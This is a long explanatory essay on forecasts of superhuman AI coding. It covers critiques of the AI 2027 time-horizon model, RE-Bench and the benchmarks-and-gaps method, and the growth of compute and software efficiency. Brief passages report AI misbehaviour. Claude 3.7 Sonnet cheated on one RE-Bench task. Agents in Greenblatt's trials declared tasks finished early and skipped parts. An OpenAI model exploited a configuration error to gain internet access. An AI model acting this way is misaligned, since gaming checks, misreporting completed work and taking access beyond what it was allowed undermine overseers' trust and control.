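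Someone who expects growth to accelerate need not accept this particular curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They fit the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity while the other gave a task horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points then, too few to choose between the curves.

The forecast's median curves also fitted the past poorly. When titotal ran them backwards from 2025, the accelerating one missed METR's earlier measurements badly and the supposedly constant one matched them only loosely. (Even the constant case accelerated in the simulation, because AI sped up research.)

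His last major complaint was about a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which the scenario's team also shared on social media. It showed an accelerating curve passing close to METR's measurements, but the model had not produced that curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The first version also plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Members of the team nevertheless cited new AI results that fell on the curve as support for the forecast.

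### What Lifland conceded

Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and answered him in late 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed that they had not developed their case for superexponential growth enough and had spent little time comparing curves. They also acknowledged the error in the speed-up calculation, which had made the median nine months too early.

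They also withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. They had taken the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it as a sign that growth was speeding up. titotal showed that the shrinking delay was evidence against acceleration. If older models were released longer after training, their release dates are too close to those of newer models, so growth looks faster than it was.

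Lifland said he had meant the graph to show a path from the model but had run out of time. The team later found that the curve also contained a programming error and lay at the edge of the range of paths the model produced. They argued that the mistake had understated their case. The model's central path had lower horizons in 2025 than the graph did, so new AIs that matched the graph were ahead of the model. This argument is fair but limited because, as the team acknowledged, those results were mostly evidence that doublings were fast and provided little evidence about whether they were getting faster.

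The coding error had caused part of the poor fit to past data. After the correction, the accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier data much better, and the constant one fitted the oldest data worse. Lifland called the good fit largely luck, since nobody had tested it before publication. The fit therefore removes an objection to the accelerating curve but doesn't give much reason to believe in it.

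titotal's point about the starting horizon got a more substantial answer. Lifland argued that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, not on the calendar. If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks today, we should also assume that its current doubling time is much longer, and that it would shorten to 4.5 months only when the horizon reached 15 minutes. The whole curve would then move to a later date. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the required horizon still has little effect on the date. Moving Lifland's threshold from 10 years to 1,200 would still add only four months. Anyone who uses the curve has to believe that the last stretch really would be that quick.

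### Why he still expects growth to quicken

After considering the criticism, Lifland decided that he should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance. His main argument concerns a future AI that outperforms people at every coding task, however long. A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and this AI's success rate would not fall below 80% at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially, because constant doubling never reaches infinity.

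METR's January 2026 note calls this a good argument. One reply is that even an AI far better than people might fail slightly more often as tasks get longer. Its horizon would then be enormous but finite, and doubling at a constant rate could eventually reach it. Lifland and Jurkovic had raised this possibility themselves in April 2025. Lifland later thought it less likely, because his definition gives an AI more time and computing power for longer tasks. He imagined human coders sped up 100-fold, who could try a task 100 times before the deadline. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognise a correct result, they would succeed 87% of the time.

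The argument is persuasive for very long task horizons, but it doesn't show when acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until long after the task horizon passes ten years. Lifland accepts that this is conceivable but expects the acceleration to show earlier.

In his second argument, he tries to explain why it would. People manage long projects by dividing them into smaller ones, noticing mistakes and changing the plan when something fails. The same skills work for a one-year project and a ten-year one, so an AI that has learned them should need few new skills to handle longer work. AI Futures Project expects that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, though both are increases of roughly 100,000-fold.

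titotal doubted that this holds for AI. Current models learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. People also learn new subjects during a long project, while an AI might need further training to do the same. Neither side has measurements of how much new skill each doubling takes, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about software work.

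To make his intuitions more precise, Lifland estimated how much harder it is to get from one length of task to another, without first calculating what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. By these estimates, the 10% curve accelerates too quickly at first and too slowly later. He expected substantial acceleration to start when horizons reached weeks or months.

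In May 2025 he had already changed the method so that acceleration could begin later, and was more likely to begin as the horizon grew. Only a quarter of the simulations now started with acceleration. This fits his argument better than a single accelerating curve from the first day, and it made his median date five months later. It also makes the claim harder to check against past data, because a curve that has not yet begun to accelerate looks exactly like one that never will.

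For its next model, the team kept the same type of curve but made each doubling 8% easier instead of 10%. A LessWrong post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, reports that setting the 8% to zero moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

### What the data can settle

To test the shape of growth, the 2026 reanalysis fitted four kinds of curve to METR's enlarged set of tasks: constant doubling, two that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. With constant doubling, the projected 50% horizon reached one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. With the more strongly accelerating curve, the dates were November 2027 and December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reached either length.

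The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date and used the data to estimate that date. The estimate hardly differed from his starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date. A METR researcher suggested that results going back to GPT-2 might show which curve fit best, but when the author added them, still no curve fit clearly better than the others.

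Growth might instead slow down. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons in February and found that recent progress lay on its straight middle part, which implies a ceiling not far away. If the horizon of about five hours that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached lay in the middle half of the curve's height, the ceiling would be between 7 and 20 hours. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was reported to have a horizon of a working week, well above that range. This is evidence against a ceiling at that level, but growth could still slow later.

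The Astra figure also doesn't show whether growth is accelerating. The 50% horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 hours in about 18 months, which is 5.3 doublings. A constant doubling time of 3.4 months fits that rise, but so does one that started at 4.2 months and shrank by 10% with each doubling, or one that started at 2.7 months and lengthened by 10% with each doubling. The table extends all three curves from March 2025, assuming the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate as the 50% horizon and leaving out adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models.

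| Curve that fits both models | 1.5 work-months | 10 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| lengthening doublings | Oct 2028 | Aug 2033 |
| constant doublings | Jan 2028 | Oct 2029 |
| shrinking doublings | Jun 2027 | Jan 2028 |

The same two measurements are compatible with dates more than six years apart. January 2028 appears twice, once for a low threshold with constant growth and once for a threshold 80 times higher with accelerating growth. Two forecasters could therefore agree on that date but disagree about what AI must be able to do and whether its growth will accelerate. To get a date, a forecaster must choose both a threshold and a curve, and METR's measurements so far don't determine either choice.

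## Estimating what benchmarks leave out

Lifland used a single adjustment to account for every difference between METR's tasks and real work, raising his required time horizon from six months to ten years. The other method in the April 2025 forecast, called benchmarks and gaps, treats those differences separately. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best human engineers on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They then added the months AI would need to master each thing that RE-Bench doesn't test. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, applied the same method and got a much later date.

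### RE-Bench and its saturation date

METR built RE-Bench from seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making chip code run faster or fine-tuning GPT-2. Each starts with working code, and the goal is to improve its performance as much as possible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means matching a solution by human experts. A very good solution can score above 1.

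The median score for people was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result in early 2025 was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with best-of-k sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several attempts.

Lifland and Jurkovic used only five of the tasks. They dropped one because a model could do well on it by luck, which best-of-k sampling would reward, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, provided the AI cost no more than a person. That score would beat about 95% of the human attempts, and they thought the best engineer would average about the same score.

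To date saturation, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores:

S = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

S is the score at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year.

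A ceiling of 2.0 looks too high. In the paper that introduced RE-Bench, METR estimated a ceiling for each of the seven tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic averaged these estimates and got 1.67, and Epoch AI calculated a maximum of 1.82. On a logistic curve with score S and ceiling L, the ratio S/(L − S) grows by a constant factor each month. For the score to rise from 0.6 to 1.5, that ratio must grow 7-fold if the ceiling is 2.0, but almost 16-fold if it is 1.67. If the curve is equally steep in both cases, the rise takes about 40% longer with the lower ceiling.

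Lifland and FutureSearch shared an 80% interval for saturation of September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic's ran only from August 2025 to November 2026.

### The seven gaps

The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, with the 80% interval in brackets. The unit is a month of AI progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
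| Large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Work without ready feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Unknown others | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

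The gaps come in order, and each estimate covers only the difficulty that remains after AI has closed the earlier gaps. To close the time-horizon gap, an AI must complete month-long software projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests to check its work. To close the feedback gap, it must do similar projects in a much larger codebase, with no tests and only a vague description of the goal.

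The time-horizon estimate was based on METR's data. Lifland guessed that an AI scoring 1.5 on RE-Bench would succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks, and he converted this to an 80% success rate on tasks lasting about 2.5 hours. The midpoint of his range for the required task length was about 90 hours, which is five doublings away. At his median of three months per doubling, that takes 15 months. His simulation, which also allowed the doubling time to change, gave 18 months.

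There was less evidence on codebases. A solution that saturates RE-Bench changes about 250 lines of code, in files totalling 500 lines. A large project at an AI company might change over 20,000 lines, in files totalling more than 500,000. Lifland's rough analysis suggested that the amount of code grows in proportion to task length. He counted the step from the time-horizon milestone to this one as two doublings, or six months, then halved that time because nothing else about the task was getting harder. FutureSearch doubted that this trend could hold for changes so unlike those in the data. Dan Schwarz, writing for FutureSearch, thought developers might need to create artificial examples of large changes for training, which could take a long time to get right.

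For cost and speed, the forecasters had data on falling prices. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance typically fell about 50-fold a year, but FutureSearch expected closer to 10-fold from then on. Lifland later corrected his own estimate, also towards a longer delay. For parallel projects and specialisation, the forecasters relied on their judgement that an AI able to close the earlier gaps would already have most of the skills needed.

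The last row allows for problems nobody had thought of. FutureSearch's main candidate for such a problem was communication between agents. The agents would have to agree on an approach, divide the work and combine the results.

FutureSearch's medians add up to 32 months more than Lifland's. Its estimates are 12 months longer for feedback, 9 for unknown problems, 8 for codebases, and 7 for cost and speed, but 5 months shorter for the time horizon. The resulting median dates for a superhuman coder were January 2032 for FutureSearch and December 2028 for Lifland. Jurkovic's was in 2027 because he expected earlier saturation and smaller gaps.

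Adding Lifland's medians by hand gives 42.5 months, which leads to a different date, mid-2030, if RE-Bench saturates in late 2026. The true median date is even later, because each of the seven gaps has a small chance of taking many years, and those chances add up. But the simulation also allowed for AI speeding up research, which brought the date forward again, and the coding error exaggerated this effect.

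### How the feedback estimates were built

An agent working on RE-Bench can check its score at any time, whereas an engineer given a vague request often has to decide what a good result would look like and may not find out for weeks whether the work was useful. The forecasters had no direct measurement of how much harder such work is for AI, so they started from things they could partly measure.

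Lifland began with best-of-k sampling, which works only if something can score the attempts. He guessed that losing it would set AI back by 1 to 18 months, and that this was 5% to 50% of the way to work that is very hard to evaluate. The whole setback would then be 2 to 20 times as large. But an AI that could already manage huge coding projects would have covered 50% to 90% of the distance, leaving 10% to 50%. The geometric midpoints of the three ranges are 4.2 months, 6.3 and 0.22, and their product is 6 months. Treating the ranges as independent 80% intervals gives 0.8 to 45 months, exactly the interval in the table. (Lifland wrote "2 to 10" for the multiplier, but only 20 fits his 5% and reproduces his result.)

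Jurkovic estimated that best-of-k sampling was worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench and made up about a third of the feedback gap. That implies a gap of 12 to 24 months, which he halved because earlier progress would already have closed part of it.

He also compared METR's messier tasks with its tidier ones. On messy tasks shorter than an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best success rate, about 60%, in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that level on the tidier tasks 15 months earlier. The lag was 7 months on tasks longer than an hour, which he considered more representative. But his final median was 3 months, lower than any of these figures. He called it mostly an intuitive guess, and thought that training on easily checked work might carry over to other work.

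FutureSearch judged AI agents to be more dependent on feedback. On RE-Bench, agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings until the score rose. At a company, an agent would also have to satisfy dozens of people whose aims conflict and change. Schwarz added that if people need six months to do a task or check the result, a company would struggle to produce training material for it much faster.

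Together the three intervals run from half a month to almost five years. Lifland's range is wide because he multiplied three uncertain quantities, each with an upper end 5 to 18 times its lower end. More data on best-of-k sampling would have narrowed the range for only one of those quantities.

### Gaps missing from the list

Critics of the method object that people are bad at predicting which skills a job requires. They expect new gaps to appear once AI has closed the listed ones, as happened with earlier benchmarks. They also point out that the list left out the best-known weakness of language models, their difficulty coming up with new ideas.

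The forecasters replied that superhuman coding doesn't require much originality and that AI can already produce some new ideas. They accepted the historical warning, noting that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. But they thought it was usually clearer with earlier benchmarks that an AI with a perfect score would still be far from replacing programmers.

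The definition of a superhuman coder supports the reply about ideas, since people would still choose the experiments. The historical objection is harder to answer. Lifland's allowance for unknown problems was 13% of his total and FutureSearch's was 20%, but neither had a record of past surprises to base it on. The list could also lead forecasters to overestimate the time needed, if progress on one gap closes more of the later ones than they assumed.

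### RE-Bench and the gaps in 2026

RE-Bench scores have risen about as fast as the forecast required. Epoch AI reports a score of 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro at the end of 2025, up from 0.61 a year earlier. The median forecast in a survey of 421 people was 1.1. Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen had predicted faster progress, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says RE-Bench was the question they did worst on. A logistic curve through the two scores reaches 1.5 in about October 2026 if the ceiling is 2.0, or February 2027 if it is 1.67.

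METR also grades RE-Bench runs as pass or fail, with the average human result after eight hours as the pass mark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 35%, although it averaged 1.13 on the original scale elsewhere, so pass rates can't be converted into scores on that scale. The best models of early 2026 could almost always match an ordinary professional's day of work on these tasks.

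The gaps have closed unevenly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave AI agents two software projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he judges that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work, after an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders to keep going. The code was poor, but the agents could write tests and keep correcting the program until it passed, so their bad decisions rarely made a project fail.

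He also asked the agents to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised well. The agents made a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

In April, Greenblatt gave broader estimates in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). He thought that when results were easy and cheap to check, AI could often do work that would take the best experts many months, at much less than the human cost. He guessed that AI matched an engineer who knew the code on jobs of about five hours, for engineering tasks picked at random inside Anthropic and weighted by value. He saw little progress on work that is very hard to verify. The agents were also bad at delegating. They often gave other agents overly specific instructions based on too little information, which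 fits FutureSearch's worry about communication.

Greenblatt's figures allow a rough check on the 2025 estimates. He put the 50% time horizon on easily checked software work at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and the METR horizon at two or three times the horizon on random tasks inside companies. The combined factor of 40 to 60 is between five and six doublings, or about two years at the 4.5-month doubling time of the April forecast. The corresponding gaps in the table (codebases, feedback, parallel projects and specialisation) add up to 8 months for Jurkovic, 12 for Lifland and 34 for FutureSearch. These are one researcher's impressions, but they suggest that Lifland's and Jurkovic's gaps were too small. The delay could exceed two years, because Redwood Research also reports that AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent.

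In Greenblatt's trials, the agents also often skipped parts of a task or declared it finished too early, a problem the table does not list separately. He could mostly compensate with better instructions and software that kept the agents working, so this gap may be easy to close. Still, the critics had predicted this kind of surprise.

The large projects may not really have been long tasks. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one reader suggested measuring a project by how long each person would have to work if unlimited newcomers could share it. By that measure, a program that takes one person a year might count as a task of a few days. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, if most big software projects are bundles of smaller jobs, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size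 moving, with some agents managing the others. A superhuman coder would then need a much shorter time horizon than Lifland's ten years. Dividing the work would help less with software built around difficult algorithms, which Greenblatt considers much harder to construct piece by piece.

Progress on open-ended work may also look slow partly because of how people judge it. A nearly correct program fails its test just as a hopeless one does, and *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that a similar effect could hide improvement in skills such as proposing research ideas. AI might get steadily better at these skills for years while its suggestions remained too weak to use, then become useful quite suddenly. If so, a forecaster who extrapolates from how useful AI's judgement is today would predict that the feedback gap will close later than it actually does.

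## Growth of compute and software efficiency, and what could slow it

The forecasts so far measure progress in months, such as 4.5 months for each doubling of the time horizon or six months to close the feedback gap. But models improve because companies train them on more chips, hire more researchers and run more experiments. Those inputs have grown steadily enough that elapsed time can stand in for them. If their growth slows, the same progress will take longer than forecast.

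Some forecasters therefore ask how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) a threshold such as superhuman coding requires, and when a company will have that much.

### From brain-sized training runs to benchmarks

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and when developers would have that much, counting expected improvements in algorithms as extra compute. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. That is a much broader event than either coding threshold.

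Tom Davidson kept the brain-based requirement in his Full Takeoff Model but divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. With his original settings, the model predicted AGI (AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2040. Because compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

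Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), also models the rest of the economy. Investment pays for effective compute, AI uses it to automate work, and the resulting growth funds more investment. With its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 also counts effective compute, but it uses METR's time horizons, rather than the brain, to estimate how much is needed.

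### How fast capability and its inputs are growing

The broadest public measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Its scale is arbitrary and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then. In the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), the highest score rose 12.5 points, or 15 a year.

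Individual scores are less certain than the trend. The 90% interval for most recent models extends two or three points on either side of the score, and Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, was 153.99 in one table and 153.06 in a later one. At 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. On that assumption, the index rises in a straight line only while effective compute grows exponentially, and it will rise more slowly if growth in the inputs slows.

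Training compute is easier to measure than software efficiency. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute for leading training runs was growing 4- to 5-fold a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used tax filings and Epoch AI's data to reconstruct OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025. That compute grew at almost the same rate as METR's time horizon, which was then doubling every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year).

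Revenue, which helps pay for the chips, has recently grown even faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI.

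If that pace continued, a threshold two years away at the old rate would be about one year away. But the estimate covers one year at one company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index consists of easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

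### How fast software improves

Estimates of software efficiency differ far more than estimates of compute. The lowest, about 3-fold a year, comes from measuring how much less compute a new model needs to predict text as well as an old one. Whitfill and colleagues got a similar figure, 3.5-fold, from time horizons.

Another approach is to estimate how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same benchmark score. The estimate is about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The range is wide partly because companies seldom publish the training compute of their recent models. Benchmark scores also reflect gains from newer training methods, which measures of text prediction miss.

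The highest estimates of efficiency gains, 16- to 60-fold a year, measure how quickly smaller models match performance a leading model has already reached. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible, can copy methods and can train on a stronger model's answers. The leading company has none of these advantages when it tries to go further, so these estimates probably overstate the gains available to it.

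Even a single method can give very different answers. Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so training compute rose roughly in proportion to size. From the smallest to the largest, compute grew about 50-fold and the Epoch index rose 13.6 points, or 8 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to 56-fold annual growth in effective compute. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, software accounts for the remaining factor of 14.

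The two smaller Llamas alone give about 11 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and software growth of only 5-fold. The two larger ones alone give fewer than 5 points and growth of almost 300-fold, which is hard to believe. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the largest Llama had relatively little training text for its size, which would make extra compute look less useful than it is.

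Lifland says that in the AI Futures Project's model, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 46-fold a year. At the 10-fold a year used earlier for illustration, growth over the same period would be about 250-fold.

This disagreement about software progress affects the forecast date much less when a forecaster sets the threshold by extrapolating a capability trend. Faster software progress means more tenfold increases in effective compute each year, but a given gain on the benchmark also requires more of them. If the compute requirement is set independently of the trend, as Cotra's is, the rate of software progress changes the date directly.

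It also matters if compute growth slows, because it determines how much of today's progress comes from compute. The table assumes that training compute grows 4-fold a year and that a slowdown to 2-fold would not affect software progress.

| Software growth a year | Compute's share of progress | Pace after compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 56% | 72% of the old pace |
| 6-fold | 44% | 78% |
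| 16-fold | 33% | 83% |
| 60-fold | 25% | 87% |

### What a slowdown would do to the date

Whitfill and colleagues think a compute slowdown would do much more damage, because companies also need compute to discover better software. In their theory, the time horizon grows in proportion to the combined growth of training compute and software efficiency:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

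Here growth means the exponential rate, and γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Software efficiency improves through experiments, but new ideas get harder to find, so in the long run:

growth of software efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, the horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β)g. Halving g therefore halves the growth of the horizon, whatever share software has in the table above.

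A test of one part of the theory used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. If the theory is right, horizon plotted against compute should form a straight line within each family when both are on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for models with too little training data. This supports the assumed link between compute and horizons but doesn't test the more disputed claim that only compute limits software research.

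If software progress also depends on researchers, it can continue while compute growth slows, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. AI that writes code would add to this research labour. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their theory would no longer hold if AI labour began to drive software progress by itself.

Applying the theory to OpenAI's spending plans from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, moves the projected date for a 50% horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033 and delays an 80% horizon of one month by seven years. The 80% date moves further because AI reaches that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth slows.

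Both dates for a 50% horizon of one work-month now look late. A work-month is about 167 hours, just over two doublings from the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The horizon would reach that length in April 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, the reported pace, or in November 2027 if it doubled every seven months, the old pace. A slowdown in 2028 would be too late to affect this milestone, though it could still delay harder ones.

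The same reasoning applies to a threshold measured in effective compute. Suppose effective compute grows 10-fold a year from January 2027, with compute and software contributing equally.

| Tenfold steps needed | Growth continues | Compute growth halves in 2029 | All growth halves in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2029 |
| 3 | Jan 2030 | May 2030 | Jan 2031 |
| 4 | Jan 2031 | Sep 2031 | Jan 2033 |
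| 6 | Jan 2033 | May 2034 | Jan 2037 |

In their April 2025 benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland and Jurkovic halved the growth of compute from 2029. They also halved the human contribution to software progress from about 2028, because they expected companies to hire more slowly. Starting the software slowdown a year earlier moves every date in the last column back by six months. In their simulation, AI's contribution to research made up for some of the loss.

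A slowdown delays only the progress that remains when it begins, so it affects later forecasts more. When Lifland updated his assumptions about compute and staff in May 2025, the median from the time-horizon method did not move, and the changes added two and four months to the other method. In the December 2025 model, which put the superhuman coder in 2031, slower growth in the same inputs added about a year. Forecasts should also be skewed toward later dates, because if AI hasn't reached the thresholds before growth slows, it could take many more years to reach them.

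### Money, chips, power and data

Spending on chips cannot keep multiplying for long. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the annual revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Unless AI transforms the economy first, revenue growth has to slow well before then, and spending on chips would slow too.

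Some critics of the April 2025 forecast expected funding to run out sooner. They argued that investors would not keep paying for ever larger losses, so a company that narrowly failed to build a superhuman coder in 2027 might not build one until the mid-2030s. Lifland thought funding was unlikely to fall so sharply, because AI close to the threshold would already be earning a lot. Revenue growth in 2026 supports his view, though it doesn't show that the companies can make a profit.

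Chip factories and power stations take years to build. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concluded that current growth in investment, data, hardware and energy could continue until 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters said in August 2026 that he had become more optimistic about spending on data centres since December, when the group last updated its inputs. The assumption of slower growth in the group's model may therefore make its dates slightly too late.

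Data is harder to forecast. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland moves his own forecast somewhat later because companies may struggle to produce enough good artificial data.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI progress, argues that the rapid growth of reinforcement learning cannot last. He estimated in October 2025 that companies had increased this training about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost a million-fold. The Epoch index showed no sign of a slowdown by June 2026, but companies may not have exhausted the growth available from reinforcement learning yet.

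METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

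### The cost of running the AI

Ord has also argued that longer time horizons come partly from spending more on each task. By his estimate, some models now cost nearly as much as a person per hour of human work. If the cost keeps rising with the horizon, AI could match a company's programmers years before the company could afford to replace them. Until then, AI would miss both coding thresholds, because they limit it to 5% of the company's compute.

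Lifland replied that extra spending cannot replace a better model. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o's horizon stopped improving at about ten minutes, however much text it was allowed to generate, while GPT-5's passed two hours. He also noted that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a similar score on a coding benchmark to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, with about a fifth as much text.

The length of the delay depends on how fast prices fall. An AI that started out 100 times too expensive would become affordable in 14 months at Epoch AI's rate of 50-fold a year, or in two years at the 10-fold a year that FutureSearch expected. Even at the slower rate, cost alone would cause a four-year delay only if the AI started out 10,000 times too expensive. High running costs could therefore cause a delay of a year or two, but a decade is unlikely unless prices stop falling.

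### Pauses and "technically feasible" forecasts

Companies and governments can also slow AI on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had tightened its security and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

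The Epoch index rises about 0.4 points in eleven days, which is too little to notice. A short pause at one company may not delay a threshold at all if another company is ahead. The new restrictions could matter more than the pause if they slow every later experiment.

A coordinated slowdown would have a larger effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one on 12 September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR's figures show Anthropic still moving about twice as fast as before, but they cover a whole year, so they can't show whether it changed its pace after September.

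The AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its forecast dates apply only if AI advances "as fast as is technically feasible". Its supplementary material had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Lifland and Jurkovic had stated a similar condition in April 2025, excluding government or self-imposed slowdowns, major catastrophes and serious supply-chain disruption.

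A forecast with this condition answers a narrower question than when the event will happen. To turn it into a calendar forecast, a reader has to add the chance of a slowdown and its likely effect:

P(by date) = P(no slowdown) × P(by date if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by date if slowdown)

One of the project's forecasters gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, assuming no serious slowdown. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the chance of an automated coder by that date to 20%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, which moves the median from an earlier date to January 2030. The 25% and 20% are invented, and people who agree completely about the technology could disagree widely about both.

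The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If governments restrict training in 2028 and no automated coder appears by 2030, the forecast won't have failed, because its condition was not met. The model already accounts for a shortage of money, which slows the growth of compute, but a law limiting compute would break the condition. If an investor withdraws because such a law seems likely, that could count as either a shortage of money or a break in the condition.

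## Models in which AI speeds up its own research

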